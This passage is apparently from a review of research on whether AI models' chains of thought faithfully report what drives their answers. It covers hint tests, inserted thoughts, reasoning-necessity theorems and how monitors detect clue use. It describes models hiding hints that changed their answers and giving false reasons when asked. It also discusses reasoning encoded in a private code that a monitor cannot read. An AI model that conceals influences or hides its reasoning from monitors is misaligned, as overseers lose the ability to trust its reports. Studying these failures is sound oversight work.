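The paper also describes a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through a chain, after which steps contribute little. But for two of the three models on PrOntoQA, the most influential step was the last of 16.

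### When the answer stays the same

A model can give the same answer after an edit either because it ignored the chain or because it noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases. They took chains with which Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, altered one step, deleted the rest and let the model continue. The model followed the mistake to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school math, 22.3% on MMLU's exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high, because people who checked a random sample put it at 24%, compared with 15% for MMLU. The order still holds, and it fits the idea that models rely more on written steps when they find a task hard.

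In the other cases, the model either carried on as if the mistake were not there or pointed it out, for example by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". A model that points out a mistake has clearly used the text. An automatic judge could not reliably tell the two apart. Depending on its instructions, it found that the model had carried on without mentioning the mistake in 4% to 89% of the total. Human annotators agreed best with the instructions that gave 89%.

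A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output followed inserted mistakes less often, in 16.8% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, and seemed to correct more of them. A reasoning model that resists an inserted mistake may therefore be checking its work, so its resistance is little evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

Redundant steps can also hide a model's dependence on its written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the written steps of 16 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55 points higher on school math with written steps than without, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time, perhaps because a later sentence repeated the result. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tries to detect such cases by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and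 once with small errors in their numbers.

The same deletions changed 8.8% of GPT-5.4's answers and 87.5% of o4-mini's. Basu and Chakraborty attribute such differences to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But they used Grok-4's behavior in their tests to classify its reasoning mode as lacking that training, so their argument is partly circular.

### Dependence and truth

Even a perfect test of dependence would not show whether an explanation is true. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument, and that argument produces the answer, the answer depends on the written reasoning even though the reasoning leaves out the hint.

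An explanation can also be true even when the answer does not depend on it. Suppose a model calculates 0.24 × 0.3 in its hidden states as soon as it reads the question about the Huhulians, then writes out the calculation and picks (D) from the stored result. Cutting the chain, inserting a mistake or replacing everything with dots would not change the answer, yet the text correctly describes the calculation that produced it. The explanation would be false only if it also claimed that the model needed to write the calculation down.

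Lanham and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and Jia and Mu say their test cannot rule out the second. Editing the text cannot distinguish the model that calculated 7.2% internally from one that had memorized the answer. Telling them apart requires evidence from the model's internal activity, from which researchers can sometimes read an answer before the text ends.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a hint can affect a model's answer through a chain of thought that does not mention the hint. They added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor favored a particular option, and collected chains that did not mention the professor. They then removed the line but kept the chains. The professor's option was still more probable than with the chain the model had originally written without the line, for all three small models and all three tasks in their main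 experiment. The hint had therefore affected the answer through the written reasoning, apparently without being mentioned there. However, the automatic judge that sorted the chains missed most mentions of the professor in a hand-checked sample, so some of the chains may have contained one. To find such influences, researchers have to change the question and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

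## Influences that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can test whether an explanation leaves out an influence on the answer by adding an influence themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They usually add a hint, a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer. Suppose a model solves the keystroke problem and correctly answers (b), 1392. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is (d), 1562. If the model now writes out some steps and answers (d), the hint probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the steps mention the professor.

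### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, runs the test in four steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains no hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. The researcher keeps the case only if the second answer differs from the first and matches the hint.
4. A keyword search or another language model checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

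The result is an acknowledgment rate:

rate = (switched answers whose chain acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hint).

If 300 of 1,000 answers switch and the chains for 120 of them acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40%. The other 700 don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them, so a chain that leaves it out may be accurate. For the 300 that switched, the hint seems to have been decisive, like the zip code in the loan example.

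Some switches to the hinted answer are accidental, since a model can change its answer for other reasons and happen to choose the hinted one. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model first answered correctly and hinting at wrong answers. Its questions are also open-ended, so a random change would rarely match the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard tasks. According to Young, some of these cues were patterns in the position of the demonstrated answers, and others were answers attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

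Zaman and Srivastava ran a similar test with the hint in the demonstrations. Black squares marked the correct option in four worked examples, and then in the real question they marked an option that the model had not chosen. Across five models, 689 answers switched to the marked option, and an automatic judge found an acknowledgment of the hint in only 6 of the chains. But many of those switches may have been accidental. On ARC (Easy), Gemma-3-4B switched to the marked option on only 69 of 2,376 questions, and on yes-no questions any change of answer is a switch to the marked option.

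### Results for reasoning models

The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), whose figures Young reports. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

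Young used the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type, for a total of 41,832 runs. One type, which reordered the options so that the target was always (A), changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five, all written into the prompt, changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that included them.

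Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table also gives the results of a second classifier, which starts with a keyword search.

| Hint | Answers switched | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
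| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Young suggests that models more readily mention hints that involve breaking rules because training encourages them to point out ethical problems. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Young also concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its size. Size explains little of the variation (R² = 0.07), but 12 models from nine families are too few to show what does explain it. The two OLMo models, which come from the same developer, scored 81.0% and 56.9%.

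DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about unauthorized access included an instruction to use the information. The model may also have changed between the two studies, and the judges applied different criteria.

### What counts as an acknowledgment

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured faithfulness rate. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied several classifiers to the same 10,276 chains. One searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counts any match as an acknowledgment. If it finds none, a panel of three language models decides. The overall rate was 82.6% with this method and 69.7% with the Sonnet judge, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint.

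The keyword search alone supposedly gives 74.4%, but that figure is doubtful because the rates the paper lists for each type of hint average about 82%.

The two main classifiers disagreed most about the professor. The one that starts with keywords counted 883 chains as acknowledgments when the Sonnet judge did not, and the reverse happened only twice. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with one classifier and seventh with the other, even though *Lie to Me* describes the model rankings as stable.

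Suppose a chain of thought begins "The professor says (d), but let me check", and then contains a counting error that leads to 1,562. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment. A stricter judge does not, because the text presents the calculation as the reason for the answer. Someone monitoring the model for outside influence would learn about the professor, which may be enough. But someone who wanted to know why the model answered (d) would be misled if the model made the error only because of the professor's opinion. Young did not check the classifiers against human labels, so it isn't clear how well either one applies its standard.

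A user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes the gap as suppression, but the prompts asked the model to select one option, and a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

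### Asking the model about the hint

A model that does not mention a hint might do so if asked. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this by giving 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions that each contained a hint to a wrong answer. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. A follow-up message then asked whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of trials, the model answered that it had noticed one.

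Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them, but the experiment doesn't show this. The hint was still in the conversation when the follow-up question arrived, so the model could find it by rereading the original question. A leading question may also prompt a yes, as Mehta acknowledges.

The 20.7% is not comparable with Young's rates either, because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. In one such trial, a tag marked a wrong option as verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for without mentioning the tag. This omission did not make the explanation inaccurate, because the tag had not affected the answer.

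In the more worrying cases, the model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint. This happened in 382 trials, about 10% of those in which the prompt did not explicitly ask the model to report hints. Some were probably ordinary mistakes, but Mehta did not run the questions without hints for comparison. The paper classifies 317 of the 382 as denials in the follow-up, which seems to conflict with the 99.4%. Perhaps these models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them.

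Mehta also told models to check each question for hints and report any they found. Every response to a question with a hint then counted as mentioning it, but 68.2% of 220 responses to questions without a hint also counted as mentioning one. If the models did report hints that weren't there, an acknowledgment obtained this way would be poor evidence that a hint existed, let alone that it influenced the answer.

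The keyword search counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice". A response that said "I see no hints here" would count as a false report, so the true rate could be much lower than 68.2%. In another comparison, the same instruction reduced accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and increased the share of answers that followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. These figures do not depend on the keyword search, but Mehta did not match the questions between conditions, so harder questions could explain some of the difference.

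### Inserting a thought into the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence in the chain of thought instead of the question. They asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of their 50 questions had one item that almost always appeared, in this case Einstein. The experiment then had three steps:

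1. The researchers inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, giving a reason to leave Einstein out.
2. The model continued from that sentence as if it had written it, and produced its list.
3. The researchers asked why the model hadn't mentioned Einstein.

Some inserted reasons were plausible, such as the claim that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The table shows how often the expected item still appeared and how often the later explanation gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

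| Model | Item still listed: extreme / plausible reason (%) | Reason disclosed: extreme / plausible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 / 43.6 | 5.1 / 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 / 7.1 | 17.9 / 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 / 13.9 | 1.0 / 14.2 |

Without an inserted thought, the item appeared more than 99% of the time, so the written reasoning clearly affected the lists. But the explanations usually gave another reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. A user who asks a model "why?" may therefore get a false answer even if the true one is in the chain of thought.

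The reported disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up responses, the same as the number of lists with an inserted thought, so they seem to have asked why the item was missing even when the list included it. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of lists after a plausible reason. If all of its disclosures came from the lists without the item, its disclosure rate for those lists was about 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%.

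Chat software often removes earlier reasoning from a conversation, so the inserted thought may no longer have been in the model's input at the time of the follow-up question. If it was gone, the model could only guess. Some replies described the thought in detail, so it must have been available in at least those cases.

Hao and colleagues found that internal activity during the false explanations resembled patterns associated with flattery and dishonesty. The correlations they report, up to 0.56, are the highest among the 50 questions, and even an honest attempt to satisfy a user might produce some of the same activity. The models' behavior is better evidence, and it shows that they often fail to report a reason that changed their answer, especially an offensive one. It does not show that they are deliberately hiding the reason.

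### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints and inserted thoughts are artificial, and a model might respond to them differently than to influences in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models ordinary questions with nothing planted in them. They put each question in two opposite forms, "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for models that gave the same answer to both.

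One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In one of these runs, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one response, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might convince a reader who saw it alone, but the two apply incompatible standards.

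A single contradiction could be an accident, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, with ten responses to each.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

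In the version published at a 2026 conference, GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49% of 4,834 pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the model that did not mention 75% of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because the hint test counts only answers that an influence seems to have changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues' rates cover every pair. A model that rarely leans strongly toward yes or no will score well on their test even if it never mentions the leaning when it occurs.

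The researchers interpret the contradictions as post-hoc rationalization of a leaning toward yes or no. They also consider whether the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. If so, the chain of thought might accurately report the facts behind the answer and leave out only the effect of the wording. As evidence against this alternative, they cite cases where a model kept its facts the same in one version and altered them in the other. They also found that internal activity partly predicted the leaning before the reasoning began. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

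The contradictions seem fairly reliable. For the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions when the researchers collected many more responses. More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024, because it sometimes invented grounds for an answer where it had declined to answer under the lower limit.

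The same paper describes models that used an illogical step to reach correct answers to hard math problems, without disclosing it. When asked about that step separately, the models classified it as illogical.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave hints out of their chains of thought. In their tests, three small models did so in about 80% or more of the cases where they switched answers. Based on several experiments, they argue that many of these chains of thought are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

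They first applied other tests to chains that had failed the hint test. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 47 of 65 cases for Qwen3-32B on one task with black squares. For Llama-3.2-3B, Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method changed at least half of the answers it could be applied to. But the results depended heavily on the hint and the model. When the hint was an answer key in metadata tags, replacing the chain with dots changed only one of Llama-3.3-70B's 659 answers.

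So many of these chains did affect the answer, but so did the loan explanation that left out the zip code.

Their next experiment asked whether a model that omits a hint once would mention it if sampled again. They measured this with faithful@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k chains acknowledges the hint. If n sampled chains switch to the hinted answer and c of them acknowledge the hint, then

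faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that 10 chains switch and 2 of them mention the professor. With k = 1, the score is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. With k = 5, it is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. If none of the chains mention the professor, it is 0 for every k.

Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B's score rose to almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was metadata or black squares, the small models' scores hardly rose in most cases. The score of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, rose with all three types of hint. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They argue that the steady rise, and the contrast between types of hint, would be unlikely if models were only occasionally faithful.

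This argument is weak. The formula guarantees that the score never falls as k increases, so a steady rise is not evidence. Different starting rates could also produce the contrast. When Gemma wrote one chain per question on ARC (Easy), it acknowledged the professor in about 17% of switched answers. If each new chain had an independent 17% chance of mentioning the professor, the score at k = 16 would be about 0.95. For metadata, the judge found 10 acknowledgments in 2,282 switched answers, and the same calculation would give a score of about 0.07.

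Errors by the automatic judge could inflate the score further. In a hand-checked sample, the judge marked about 11% of chains that had no acknowledgment as having one. At that rate, it would wrongly mark at least one of 16 such chains about 85% of the time. The other models' lower scores suggest that it made errors less often on at least some of them.

Repeated sampling could still help an auditor, who might find a mention of the professor after reading 16 chains. But most users read only one chain, and a score of 0.9 does not mean that chain is likely to mention the hint.

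Researchers measured how much of an unmentioned hint's effect passes through the text by removing the hint but keeping the chain of thought written with it. They measured the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the chain written without it. Suppose the hinted option starts with a probability of 0.1. If it rises to 0.5 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, the effect through the text is 0.4 and the direct effect is 0.2.

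Metadata mostly influenced the answer directly, while black squares mostly influenced it through the text. For the professor hint, the larger of these two effects varied with the model and task. For Qwen3-32B, the chains written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the effect of metadata through the text was negative.

Some of the chains of thought show how a hint can influence the reasoning without being mentioned. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which supported the hinted answer. In another, it skipped options it had considered when there was no hint.

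These results are evidence against the idea that such chains are written only after the answer is settled. But someone who reads about the electrical path would still not learn that a hint changed how the model interpreted it. Zaman and Srivastava say the hint test measures whether a model's explanation includes a known influence, and they recommend using other tests alongside it. That seems right, as long as failing the hint test still counts as a serious omission when the reader wants to know what would have changed the answer.

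### Whether the test still works on frontier models

The test works only on models that use hints. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that the model used hints much less often than earlier ones, and almost never in some settings. In its September report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company said that it no longer had a workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

That conclusion was too strong. When researchers repeated the test on thirty models in 2026, including ten from Anthropic, every model followed some hints to wrong answers. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the older ones did, but far more often than "almost never". Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to a user's opinion, but it followed a visual marker in the demonstrations to a wrong answer on 24% of the eligible questions.

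For many leading models, outsiders can see only summaries of the reasoning. The full chain of thought may mention the hint even when the summary does not, so acknowledgment rates for these models are not comparable with those for models whose reasoning is fully visible.

The results also depend on whether the hint is right. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Part of such a gap can be an artifact, because a hint to the right answer can only change an answer that was wrong at first, and the model may solve the problem on its second attempt without using the hint. *CRoS* avoids this by using only hints to wrong answers, but if models acknowledge those more readily, it will overestimate how often they report hints in general.

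Most of these hints also state an answer, so a model can follow one without mentioning it. Leaving the hint unmentioned is harder if the model has to do a real calculation to use it.

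## Tasks that require written reasoning

Following a hint such as "the answer is (d)" takes only one forward pass, but if the hint is a calculation too long for one pass, the model has to write something down in order to use it. This is the main reason to expect chains of thought to be informative on hard tasks. The argument goes like this:

1. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps one after another.
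2. Some problems need more consecutive steps than that.
3. To solve such a problem, the model has to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, and only written tokens can take a result from the top layers back to the bottom.
4. The chain of thought for such a problem must therefore contain reasoning that the answer depends on.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, therefore recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internals as from its written reasoning.

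### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt lists eight pointers, A→F, B→D, C→H, D→G, E→B, F→C, G→A and H→E, and the question is where you end up after following four pointers from A. A person would go from A to F, then to C, H and E, and each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

A model that writes down each letter needs only one lookup per pass. Once the model has written F, an attention head can find the entry that begins with F and copy the letter after the arrow, much as an induction head does. The same few layers work for every step, so following 1,000 pointers takes more passes but no more layers.

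If the model writes no intermediate steps, it has to do all the lookups in one pass. At one lookup per layer, a 32-layer model could follow at most 32 pointers, but it could follow more by combining jumps. In the first round, it looks up the pointer's pointer for every letter, which gives a table of two-step jumps that includes A→C and C→E. In the second round, it combines pairs of these jumps, which gives the answer, A→E. Each round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. Because attention reaches only earlier text, this works only if the entries come in a suitable order or the prompt repeats the table.

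A problem may also have a shortcut. These eight pointers form a loop, so 1,000 steps are exactly 125 laps and end back at A. A model that detects the loop does not need to take all 1,000 steps.

### The theorems

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that in one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. They assume that the number of layers does not depend on the input length n, and that the model stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision.

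Following pointers is among the hardest problems in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory on an input of size n. If L is larger than TC⁰, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer of this kind can follow pointers correctly in one forward pass for tables of every size.

In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal let the model write tokens before it answers:

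| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, but nothing outside L |
| Proportional to n | Among other things, any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a small change to how the transformer rescales its hidden states, and attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions.

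Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for models whose numerical precision stays fixed as the input grows. With T written steps, such a model can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate at each step, so the text serves as the circuit's memory.

These theorems support the first three steps of the argument, but they are about inputs of unlimited length, so they don't show how many steps a particular model can perform in one pass. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Filler such as rows of dots does not overcome the limit, because it carries no results back to the first layer.

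The first premise also depends on the architecture. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before producing output, so it can take more consecutive steps without writing. Until recently, extra loops tended to overwrite correct intermediate results. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a network that learns which earlier results to keep. The network solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles and was still improving after more than 20,000 effective steps. It has only 7 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot's model, but it shows that long sequential reasoning doesn't require text.

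### What the necessary text can leave out

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a reader can learn how the model got the answer because the model had to write something. In the theorems, a written token only has to carry information to later passes. A model could write the pointer chain as "F, C, H, E", or it could use a private code in which "river" stands for F and "lamp" for C, and both would work equally well as memory.

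The text may also show only part of the computation. A model that can follow two pointers in each pass needs to write only "C, E", so a reader would not see F or H. As models do more in each pass, they can leave out more steps.

The written reasoning may also omit why the model chose a method. Suppose the prompt contains two tables of pointers, and a user's remark leads the model to use the second. Following the pointers may take many written steps, but choosing the table might take only a single forward pass. The chain of thought could then record every lookup correctly without mentioning the remark, just as the loan explanation left out the zip code.

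### METR's experiment with harder clues

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether models leave these things out in practice by making the clues in a hint test harder to use. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B difficult math problems with whole-number answers, which are impractical to guess. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly when the prompt included a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

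The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles. One was a record of a software change that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. Another was an email containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, followed by a reply saying the target was the riddle's solution plus 4.

To find out which clues required writing, METR asked each model to solve each clue immediately and estimated the probability it gave to the right answer. METR classified a clue as requiring a chain of thought if this probability was 1% or less, and as trivial if it was 99% or more. Three clues from Anthropic's earlier tests, including the Stanford professor's opinion, were trivial for every model. Those tests had therefore measured openness only on clues that the models could solve without writing.

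METR then applied two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard required the chain to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one only required it to show every major step of working out the clue. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model claims it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then later adds 7 to get 23, the chain fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one. If the model instead attributes 23 to divine inspiration, the chain fails both.

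With complex clues, models were almost always faithful under the relaxed standard, but still not reliably faithful under the strict one. Among 21,272 responses that used clues requiring a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Because the models needed to write out their reasoning, they showed their calculations, but they did not reliably say that the calculations came from the clue.

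The count of three may be too low, because METR checked by hand only the responses that an automatic judge had flagged. Some clues in the "requires" group may also have been solvable without written steps. A model that writes pages about the original problem has more positions to compute in than one that must answer immediately, and it might use some of them to work on the clue. If so, the models' openness about the clues is more impressive, but it is less clear that they were open because they had to be.

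The models usually ignored the clues at first, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use the clues more. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

### Simple and complex hints on newer models

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that models follow complex hints openly or not at all, but they tested only Gemini models. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the comparison on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5. For each model, they selected 60 graduate-level science questions that it answered correctly at least half the time. They asked these questions with no hint, with a simple hint that gave a wrong answer, and with a complex hint that the model had to calculate.

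One of their complex hints numbers the options A = 0, B = 1 and so on, then gives the answer as option (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to (C).

With simple hints, every model was more likely to choose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint than to choose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was close to zero, and at most 5 points.

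These results fit the necessity argument, but there are other explanations. Dhoot and Hao point out that a model might ignore a complex hint because it can't work it out or because it is less inclined to. Part of the contrast could also come from the judge applying different standards. For simple hints, it checked whether the chain attributed the answer to the hint, while for complex hints it checked whether the chain showed the calculation, which is closer to METR's relaxed standard.

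A further experiment measured necessity directly, using five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. The measure is

decode-necessity = (accuracy at working out the hint with a chain of thought) − (accuracy when answering immediately).

If a model is right 100% of the time with a chain of thought and 30% without, its decode-necessity is 0.7. Almost every model could work out every kind of hint with a chain, so the differences came from how well each did without one. OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b had to write out their reasoning to solve simple deductive puzzles, but most of the other models did not. Most models had to do so to multiply large numbers, though Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

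The multiplication result is less impressive than it sounds because the task has a shortcut. One hint requires computing (4657 × 3286) mod 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number. When divided by 4, 57 leaves a remainder of 1 and 86 leaves 2, so the answer is 1 × 2 = 2. This shortcut would explain why accuracy without a chain of thought hardly changed as the numbers got longer. Another kind of hint is closer to a chain of pointers. It starts with x = 3 and replaces x with (83x + 15) mod 97 three times, giving 70, then 5, then 42. This calculation has no equally obvious shortcut.

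Models were mostly open about using these hints, even when they didn't need to reason in writing. For every combination of model and task, they concealed the hint in less than 30% of the cases where they followed it, and concealment had little or no correlation with whether they needed written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so anyway, and much of the openness here seems to come from the tendency. Such openness is less secure, because further training could remove the tendency without changing what the model can compute in one pass.

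### Monitorability

Overseers often want to know something narrower than how a model reached its answer, such as whether it cheated. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Chain-of-thought monitorability is the part that depends on reading the written reasoning.

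A rationale can be unfaithful but still monitorable. The model that claims to have dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 misreports where the idea came from, but anyone reading its rationale would suspect that it had not solved the original problem. Even an accurate rationale can be hard to monitor if the model records its steps in a form the overseer can't interpret.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe the second problem mathematically. Monitoring requires the chain of thought and the output to have mutual information above zero, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This is not sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract information that the text contains. The private code for the pointer chain is an extreme example, since its words determine the answer but a monitor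 without the key can't extract any information from them.

METR measured monitorability by having OpenAI's o3 model judge whether a response had relied on a clue. The detector saw the math problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It still flagged about 99% of the responses that used a clue when models could use the clue without written reasoning. A correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if the reasoning before it never solves the problem. This sign would be less useful on tasks where a model can easily write a convincing argument for any answer.

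*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, multiplies the two rates into a single score. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962 ≈ 0.96. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

A detector with a high score can still raise many false alarms when misbehavior is rare. If one response in 1,000 used a clue, METR's detector would correctly flag about 99 responses in 100,000 and wrongly flag about 3,800, so only about one flag in 39 would be right.

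### Reasoning without written steps

The necessity argument applies only to tasks beyond what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that limit has been rising. Researchers measure it as the time a person would need to solve the hardest problems a model can solve without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the limit at about three minutes and found that it was growing exponentially. If that growth continued at the same rate, the limit would reach 25 minutes by 2030.

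GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has already passed that. AISI found that without written steps it could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model in AISI's earlier tests managed about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The two sets of estimates may not be directly comparable, because they depend on the choice of problems, but the jump within AISI's own tests is large.

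A student who takes forty minutes on a problem may spend most of that time trying approaches that fail, while a model might recognize the right one immediately and need only a short calculation. The student's time therefore doesn't measure how many consecutive steps the solution needs, and the result doesn't conflict with the theorems. It means that a problem can be hard for people without requiring a model to write out its reasoning.

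OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. It found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of ¼, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Raising those probabilities to ½ lowers the perplexity to 2. A link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning makes sense, because a base model predicts each token in one pass, so training rewards it for doing more useful computation within that pass.

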